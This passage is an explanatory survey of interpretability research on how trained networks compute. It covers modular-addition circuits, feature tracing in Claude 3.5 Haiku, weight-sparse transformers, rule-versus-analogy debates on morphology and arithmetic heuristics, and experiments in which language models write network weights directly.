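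McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all of these networks as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. For 100 + 50, the circle with k = 14 gives high scores to 37 and its neighbours on that circle, including 21, 29, 45 and 53. Other circles give high scores to other groups, and only 37 scores high on all of them. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this in networks with different architectures.

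The 2025 papers mainly revise the account of how the network combines the two numbers. In their accounts, the network still places numbers on circles and adds up waves of several frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found the circular arrangement and examines it in a two-layer ReLU network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric formulas in an image generator that received its numbers as pictures.

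Multiplication at first seemed to work differently, because earlier analyses found every frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong kind of Fourier transform. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power. For instance, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³), a network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

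### Two steps to a state capital

A commercial language model is much harder to study than a network that does only one kind of sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in the model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for its ReLU-type layers that uses 30 million "features" instead of the original units. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a given text, the researchers graphed which features influenced which others, then tested the graph by changing the corresponding values in Haiku itself.

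One text was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the other, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it output something other than a capital. The researchers then ran the model on a similar sentence about Oakland and recorded which features represented California. Using a version of the interchange intervention, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California features instead, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

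This result is hard to explain by a memorised link from Dallas to Austin alone. Something in the middle of the network represents the state, and later parts use it to find the capital. But the test covers only one sentence and a few substitutions. Some substitutions outside the United States needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, and the model uses a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

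In another case, researchers gave Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results, and it suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the description never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it also represented. As in a MYCIN consultation, findings support a diagnosis and the diagnosis affects the next question, but no numbered rule connects them.

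### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The first path is only approximate, and the second works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, so neither is a complete method of addition.

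The researchers tested the paths by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The first result fits the proposed mechanism well, but the second fits only roughly.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also responds in texts that contain no addition problem. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the feature was active where the model had to predict the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. This is close to what Davies required of a tacit rule, because one mechanism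 affects the answers to many differently worded inputs.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe calculations by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through a different process. In Quine's terms, the rule for carrying digits fits Haiku's answer but does not guide it. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what its weights do.

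The study has serious limits. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even there, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The substitute model reproduces Haiku imperfectly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attends to one word rather than another.

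*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a further problem with this type of substitute. In a small artificial model whose true circuits were known, the substitute gave the right outputs but hid the intermediate stages by turning multi-step computations into sums of single steps. This is a reason to distrust graphs that show no intermediate step, but it is less of a threat to the Dallas result, where the graph did show one and the swap changed the original model's output.

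Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary units can describe its computations as sparsely as learned features can, so researchers may not always need a substitute for those units. The team traced circuits directly in the ordinary units, which removes one source of error.

### Circuits in models with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, instead of untangling a finished model. After each training step, a program kept only the largest weights in each array and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each unit had only a few connections for the researchers to follow.

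They then gave the models twenty simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with every other part frozen at its average value. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit's parts, the model did badly on the task.

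One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it amounts to a short program:

```
is_quote   = high if the token opens a quotation, otherwise low
quote_type = positive for a double quote, negative for a single quote
closing    = quote_type at the position where is_quote is high
```

Two units in the first ReLU-type layer compute `is_quote` and `quote_type`. An attention head in a later layer uses `is_quote` as its key and `quote_type` as its value, so the last position retrieves the type of the opening quotation mark. The condition "if the text opened with a double quote, close it with a double quote" therefore corresponds to a few weights that a person can identify.

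Another task is to decide whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. The model uses an average rather than a count of the opening brackets. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with two brackets. If the list grows to twenty tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model closes it with only one.

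Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full, unpruned model. They also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment earlier in the code. Because they understood the mechanism, they could predict mistakes that tests on ordinary examples would have missed.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a piece of text, which determines how the code can add to it. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers were less sure of this account, because individual parts of the circuit were harder to interpret. They had chosen all three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

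### Whether sparsity changes what a model learns

Forcing most weights to zero could make a model learn simpler procedures than it would otherwise. But evidence from Gao and colleagues suggests that these sparse models and ordinary dense ones learn at least partly the same procedures. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, and both kinds of model mostly predicted the same tokens well or badly.

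The researchers also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. In one of these sparse models, they changed the signal for a double quote to the signal for a single quote. Translating this change into the dense model made it much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Because these sparse models were trained to match the dense one, the experiment doesn't show that a sparse model trained by itself would learn the same circuit.

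Sparsity also does not guarantee one general rule for each task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined models released by Gao and colleagues, including one with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. The models used largely different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task.

Drori (2026) challenges the pruning program more directly in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn such a rule. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match the name,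 needed about 10 parts. The search can itself produce the behaviour it is supposed to find, as with the powerful maps that Sutter and colleagues tested.

Drori also found parts that had one role in the pruned circuit and another in the complete model. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Pruning used only sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, but the complete model got 81% of those sentences right. The complete model must therefore have used a better method than those circuits.

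Drori blames the pruning program rather than sparse training. Drori also notes that most of these tests set removed parts to zero, which may be less faithful than freezing them at their averages. The bracket circuit is also better supported than a circuit known only from pruning, because it predicted errors in the complete model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion from models at five levels of sparsity, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs.

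Another way to test sparse training is to look at individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is of limited use for most language models because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect to use sparse training for the most advanced models.

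### Procedures that no one wrote

The small transformer learned to put numbers on circles, and Haiku learned to work out the last digit of a sum separately from its size, without anyone instructing them to. Anthropic's summary of the Haiku research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, likewise describes language models as learning their own strategies during training, without direct programming by humans.

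The files contain no written description of these procedures either. A safetensors file for the modular-addition network would contain neither a cosine formula nor a list of the five frequencies, and the engine could run it without a cosine function. If the engine instead loaded the weights saved after 1,400 passes through the training data, the network would get the training pairs right and most other sums wrong.

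## Heuristics, analogy and memorised cases in trained networks

Addition modulo 113 follows one exact rule, but much of what language models do is less regular. Most English verbs form the past tense with -ed, some change a vowel (sing, sang), and others do not change (hit, hit). A network could learn the rule and a list of exceptions, or it could form each past tense based on how similar the verb is to verbs in its training data. Researchers were debating these two possibilities decades before today's chatbots.

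### The past-tense dispute

In 1986, the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that converts a verb's stem into its past tense (*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*). Its input units stand for features of the stem's sound, and its output units for features of the past tense's sound. Every input unit connects to every output unit, and all the weights start at zero. When an output unit is wrongly off, the training program slightly raises the weights from the active inputs, and it lowers them when the unit is wrongly on. No unit stands for a verb or for the rule "add -ed".

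Children often begin with correct forms such as "came", later say "comed" or "camed", and eventually return to "came". They can also produce "ricked" from the invented verb "rick". Many researchers took this as evidence that children learn a rule and at first apply it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland's network went through a similar sequence, and they concluded that lawful behaviour can come from a mechanism with "no explicit representation of the rule". They compared the mechanism to a honeycomb, where balls of wax press on one another and form a pattern that a rule can describe, even though the wax contains no statement of the rule.

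They also tested the network on 72 regular verbs that it had not met in training. It could produce several candidates for each verb, and they counted those whose strength passed a threshold:

| Candidates above the threshold | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one other | 12 |
| Only incorrect forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that the correct past-tense form passed the threshold for 60 of the 66 verbs that had any candidate above it. *On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) reports a count of 24 failures out of 72 in the same results. The network's answers included "membled" for "mail", and for "jump" it had no candidate above the threshold.

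Pinker and Prince blamed the lack of a variable. The rule "add -d to the stem" works for any stem, whatever it sounds like, just as `CNTXT` in a MYCIN rule can stand for any organism. The network had only connections between particular sounds, so it could fail on a verb whose sounds were too unlike those it had trained on. In their view, people produce regular forms by rule and memorise irregular ones. This would explain why "forwent" sounds odd to people who are comfortable with "forgo", while the past tense of a rare regular verb such as "incommode" sounds no odder than the verb itself.

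They cared whether parts of a network correspond to steps of a rule-based procedure, which is roughly what causal abstraction now tests. They did not argue that a network cannot contain rules. They pointed out that failing to find a rule among a network's units means little, because a circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem-prover shows no rules either.

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the dispute. McClelland and Patterson argued that a rule of this kind should appear suddenly and ignore a verb's sound and meaning, whereas children learn the past tense gradually and are sensitive to both. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) reports that a newer type of network overcame many, but not all, of Pinker and Prince's objections and handled verbs left out of its training. Many of the failures they identified in 1988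 therefore came from one early design rather than from networks in general. But a network that gets new verbs right could be using either a rule or the verbs' resemblance to ones it was trained on.

### Nouns in -ity and -ness

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues tried to distinguish rules from analogy in GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They studied how it turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in -able usually take -ity (availability) and those ending in -ish take -ness (selfishness), but adjectives ending in -ive or -ous vary. The variable endings help distinguish rules from analogy, because both predict the same nouns for the regular endings.

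The team generated 50 invented adjectives for each of these four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that none occurred in the training text. They recorded whether GPT-J gave the -ity or the -ness noun the higher probability, and compared its choices with those of two simpler programs that had learned from adjectives and nouns in the same text. The study's preprint, *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), describes both programs. The rule program looks for features that pairs of words share, turns them into rules, and merges these into more general ones. It then applies whichever matching rule has been most accurate. The analogy program stores every example and makes no rules. It adds up a new adjective's similarity to the stored adjectives that take -ity and to those that take -ness, and chooses the ending with the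 larger total.

Each program had one version that counted every word once and another that counted every occurrence. Both versions of the rule program gave the invented adjective "pepulative" the ending -ity, because their best rule assigns -ity to adjectives ending in -tive. One of the closest neighbours of "pepulative" is "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times but "manipulativity" only 26 times. The version of the analogy program that counted occurrences therefore gave "pepulative" the ending -ness, as GPT-J did.

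The table gives the percentage of invented adjectives for which each program agreed with GPT-J:

| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

This is modest support for analogy. The best program's predictions still differed from GPT-J's choices on about 30% of the adjectives ending in -ive or -ous, where random guessing would differ on about half. For -ive, its lead over the rule program that counts occurrences was not statistically significant. The other analogy program did worse than both rule programs, so the result depends on counting occurrences as well as on using analogy.

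Hofmann and colleagues also used real words. In the rule-based theories they tested, speakers do not store the regular forms that a rule produces, so the frequency of such a form should not matter. The team took adjectives for which the training text contains only one of the two possible nouns, and measured how strongly GPT-J favoured that noun over the missing one. In all ten classes of adjective, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for nouns that occurred ten times or fewer, even for adjectives ending in -ish and -less, which almost always take -ness. The team concluded that GPT-J handles none of the ten classes by rule.

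That conclusion is too strong, because training a language model raises the probability of words that occur often, so a network with both a rule and memories of common words would show the same effect. The invented adjectives avoid this problem, but for regular endings they cannot distinguish the two explanations. The study also compares only outputs, so in Quine's terms it shows which description fits GPT-J better, but not what guides the model.

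The evidence for the reliance on frequency is stronger. When 22 native English speakers chose nouns for the invented adjectives, the analogy program that counts each word once matched them best overall. GPT-J matched the speakers less well than any of the programs did, and the newer GPT-4 agreed with their majority choice for only 44% of the -ive adjectives and 40% of the -ous ones. Both models are several generations old. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained to inflect verbs. When irregular verbs made up 90% of the training set, accuracy on regular verbs fell to between 24% and 29%.

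### Arithmetic with many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, using short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. To find which parts of the model affect the answer, they used interchange interventions, replacing values inside the model with those from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the ReLU-type layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance on each type of problem.

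The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these units responds to different pairs of numbers. Many units follow a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer on only some inputs. For example, unit 12,439 in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other heuristics depend on whether a number is even or falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of heuristic.

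Several imprecise rules can together produce an exact answer. As a simplified example, suppose a network is calculating 226 − 68. One unit adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer ending in 8, and a third to every answer from 155 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three points. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way, by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit.

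To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. They also chose units to switch off for each problem, using only the heuristics that should apply to it. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off 25 randomly chosen heuristic units per layer did much less damage. They found the same pattern at every stage of training they tested, so the heuristics had not replaced an earlier general method during that period.

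The heuristics also helped to explain Llama3-8B's mistakes. On problems the model got wrong, the relevant units gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on problems it got right, although there were no fewer of them.

This evidence is stronger than a comparison of outputs, because the researchers predicted which units a problem needs and then removed them. But they defined the heuristic types themselves after looking at the units, and might have missed a pattern that people do not easily recognise. Their models also read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time could more easily learn the column method taught in schools.

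### Weights for recall and weights for reasoning

If a network contains both memorised cases and general methods, they might depend on different parts of its weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such a division in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights, and the curvature of the loss in that direction describes how sharply the error rises when the weights shift that way.

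A direction that matters for one memorised passage has a high curvature for that passage but almost none for other texts, so its average curvature is low. A direction that many texts use has a high average. The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens, then removed the low-curvature directions from some of the weights in three of the model's 32 layers. They did not have to tell the procedure which passages to erase. The model had recited almost all of a set of passages from its training data word for word, and after the edit it recited 3.4% of them. The table shows how much of its original accuracy it kept on different tasks:

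| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, including the correct number for each city, but added the numbers incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

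This fits the finding that arithmetic relies on narrow heuristics but does not confirm it. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the low-curvature directions could contain a precise mechanism that the model uses for few texts, rather than memorised sums. A circuit like the one for modular addition might be as easy to damage as memorised sums.

The scores for logical reasoning are also weaker evidence of logic than they look, because a model can keep its score on a logic test without following the rules of logic. The researchers give an example in which the edit corrected the answer to "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both versions of the model wrongly worked out "False or not (True)" as true. The original then joined this to the last "False" with "or" and answered true. The edited model used "and" and correctly answered false, but only because of how its mistakes combined.

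### A rule with one case withheld

The studies of nouns and arithmetic describe what particular models learned, but they don't show that a transformer is limited to resemblance and partial rules. Gray designed an experiment to test that stronger claim. It uses a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This rule is XOR extended to three inputs, so it has eight possible input patterns.

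Gray withheld one pattern. Wherever it occurred, the training program ignored the network's prediction for that cell, so the network never received the correct value. However, the network had to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for the withheld pattern therefore caused errors in nearby cells one step later, and the training program did count those errors.

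Predicting by resemblance fails here. Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, whose correct value is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one place, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. A majority vote among all seven remaining patterns also fails, because four give 0 and three give 1. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods, and methods that combine decision trees, must get the withheld pattern wrong.

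Small two-layer transformers sometimes worked out the missing cases. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. After 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded, and the best networks were right every time. A different rule based on five cells was easier, and all ten runs succeeded with 8 of its 32 patterns withheld. When the network predicted only one step of that rule, none of the ten runs succeeded. The errors in later steps evidently allowed the networks to infer the withheld patterns.

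Gray also fitted a formula to the networks' outputs and found that it matches XOR. This adds little evidence, because a formula with eight adjustable numbers can match any rule for eight patterns. Measurements inside the networks are more informative. Simple tests could not recover the XOR value after the first layer but recovered it almost perfectly after the second, so the networks compute it between those two points.

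In another experiment, a network had to identify which two operations, out of seven, linked a series of numbers. It trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. Gray analysed four withheld pairs in detail, and the network's average accuracy on them ranged from 28% to 73%. The similarity methods reached at most 18%. The network wrote out the names of the operations, and it was much less accurate when it did not write the intermediate steps.

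The title, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, is slightly misleading, because the training data contained the consequences of the missing case. The results still rule out the claim that transformers can predict new cases only by their similarity to old ones. They do not show how often large language models use anything other than similarity, and Gray accepts that these models often rely on similarity when it works.

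### Whether a set of heuristics is a logical process

A network that subtracts by heuristics has no general rule for subtraction, but it does have if-then rules, such as "if the result is between 150 and 180, raise the scores of those answers", even though they aren't written out in any file. MYCIN also combined hundreds of partial rules with numerical strengths, and its rule about *Bacteroides* was useless for identifying most other organisms. If MYCIN's knowledge base contained logic, it is hard to deny that a set of heuristics can too.

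The comparison isn't exact, because MYCIN's engine tested each condition as written, whereas the units in Llama3-8B follow their heuristics loosely. Nikankin and colleagues counted a match when more than 60% of the relevant problems overlapped. Still, these conditionals are much better evidence than the decision tree that anyone can derive from a ReLU network with random weights. The conditionals concern the numbers in the problem, and removing the units has roughly the effects the researchers predicted.

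The heuristics do not guarantee a correct answer. Column subtraction, carried out correctly, provably gives the right answer for any two numbers. Adding up hints and choosing the highest score is also a definite procedure, but it can give a wrong answer even when every step works as usual, so it is an algorithm for choosing an answer rather than for subtraction.

Analogy is also a procedure. Hofmann and colleagues' analogy program stores only examples, but its code compares, adds and chooses in the same way for every adjective. A neural network separates procedure from examples less clearly. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that their network could be seen as one large rule or as a store of associations, but they thought neither description was quite right, because similar examples use the same weights and blend together.

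### Proofs written by language models

A language model can also write out an argument, and the logic of that text is separate from the logic of the weights. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, maps some smaller part of a certain infinite-dimensional space into itself, as rotating a globe maps its axis onto itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator without this property. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

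A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an accepted proof is valid however the model arrived at it. The problem was still open, so the model cannot have copied the whole proof from its training data. The complete system, which includes the weights, the engine and the text the model can reread as it writes, can produce new, logically valid arguments.

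The weights must contribute a great deal to finding a proof. If a proof had 2,000 tokens and the model had only two options for each, there would be 2^2000 possible texts, a number with more than 600 digits. Guessing and checking would never find the proof, so something has to narrow the options. The engine cannot do this alone, because with random weights it would produce nonsense.

However, the proof does not show how the weights narrow them. A valid line might come from a general rule of inference, from many heuristics about what usually works, or from resemblance to earlier proofs. A reliable system can also have an unreliable part. If only one attempt in a thousand were valid, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten valid proofs, and a checker could pick them out.

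The written steps are not a reliable record of the process either, as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 showed. To learn what produced a line of a proof, researchers would have to trace and alter the forward passes that generated it, as they did with the sentence about Dallas.

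## Weights written from a program compared with weights set by training

Tracr's letter-counting network and the network that learned modular addition both contain an algorithm, but they differ in architecture and task. The effect of training is easier to see when two networks share both and differ only in the source of their weights. Researchers made several such comparisons in November 2026, after a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that a language model could write a network's weights directly.

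### Reading, writing and editing weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks but did not let it write training loops. In one experiment, Astra had to identify which game a network played from a printout of the network's 17,253 weights, and it was right about all four networks.

In another experiment, Astra wrote a network for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra had the game's rules and source code, and produced every weight in a single reply without running anything. The network scored 517. A network with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts weights to raise a reward. On two other games, Seaquest and Asterix,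 the trained networks did better than the written ones.

In the best-known result, Astra changed 0.016% of the about 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Qwen's main problem was that it got stuck in loops. Astra's edit mostly allowed it to finish its answers, using mathematics that training had already put in its weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the original figures, in which the share of answers cut off at the maximum length fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. Takehi and colleagues' attempt to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, failed, and so did Kundu's attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

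*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the edit worked. The researchers' prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to find a direction in Qwen's internal values that distinguished the two. It then changed the weights in two layers to counteract that direction. The paper shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a network's internal values in a chosen direction during a forward pass.

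In Kundu's replication, Claude Opus 5.5 raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% with a different edit, which changed the end of the network. Part of the edit made the choice of each token more random, and this part alone raised the score to about 21%. Users can normally adjust the same randomness with a setting in the inference engine, so some of the improvement did not require new weights.

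Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps as Astra. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Takehi and colleagues presented different techniques as one ability. Astra read raw numbers unaided only in experiments on small networks. It used Python whenever it worked on a language model, and for the Qwen edit it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

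These objections are about how impressive Astra is. They don't settle what the written Breakout network contains, and that network is the most useful one to compare with a trained network.

### A Breakout program in 815 weights

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the main experiments over three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The team then created two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515 on both, while its network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. Astra was therefore working from the game's code rather than recalling a network from its training data.

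Goworek and colleagues suspect that the PPO networks were poorly tuned, so the high scores do not prove that writing weights is better than training them. They cite a 2024 result of 679 for a tuned version, although its scoring may have differed.

The architecture is small. The board has 100 cells, and six inputs for each cell record which kinds of object are there. These 600 inputs feed two layers of 32 units, followed by six outputs for the possible actions. With biases, this makes 20,486 weights. Only 815 of them are nonzero in Astra's network, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. The Turing team compared the weights with those of another written network and a trained one:

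| | Written by GPT-6 Astra | Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Median size | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest size | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

Large weights make units behave like switches. For example, the formula ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) gives 0 if x is zero or less and 1 if x is 0.001 or more. If x is a whole number, such as how many columns to the right of the paddle the ball will land, the result is always 0 or 1. With a multiplier of 0.08 instead of 1,000, the result rises gradually and reaches 1 only when x is 12.5.

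Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate the written network back into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. One finished in about four minutes and the other in about six. Each Python program chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested.

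The two translations also agreed about what the parts do. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network depends on the bricks. This design matches the one Astra described when it wrote the weights.

The translators worked out the programs from the weights, without seeing how the network behaved, and the programs matched the behavior of Astra's network even on boards that could never occur in the game. This is good evidence that the network implements the program. The file contains the conditions that decide where the paddle goes, although, like a compiled program, it has no readable if-statement.

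Models could write such programs before they could turn them into weights. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but the network it wrote scored 31. Astra's program scored 696, and its networks averaged 457. Goedecke compares writing weights directly to writing machine code, an impressive trick that normally gives worse results than writing source code and compiling it.

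### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits this method because a few rules are enough to play it well. Goworek and colleagues also tried recognising handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a short set of rules. Each image in this standard test has 784 pixels, and the network again had two layers of 32 units. Astra had to write the weights without seeing any of the images. The team compared the resulting networks with one trained on 60,000 images, and with a simple method that averages the training images of each digit and picks the digit whose average is closest to the new image.

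| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
| Comparison with ten average images | 82.0% |
| Weights set by training | 96.7% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so Astra had turned some knowledge of digits into weights. The first layer detected ink in certain regions (strokes, bars and the insides of loops), and the second compared the results with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s.

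A person might describe a 9 as a loop on top of a line. A program needs rules for which patterns of pixels count as a loop, including loops that are slanted, squashed or not quite closed, and for when an open loop makes the digit a 4 instead. Each added rule creates new borderline cases. Training does not require anyone to write these rules. Each training image changes many weights slightly, and after thousands of images the weights reflect regularities in people's handwriting that nobody has listed.

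The averaging method shows how much depends on the examples. Its ten average images consist of 7,840 numbers that nobody would arrive at by thinking about the shapes of digits. The procedure that uses them takes only a few lines of code, yet it easily beats Astra's more elaborate design.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to written weights, since the other two methods used images that Astra never saw. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 more help with a similar task. After each attempt, the model saw how accurate its network was and which digits the network confused. The model still relied on hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

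### Exact algorithms and rough rules for language

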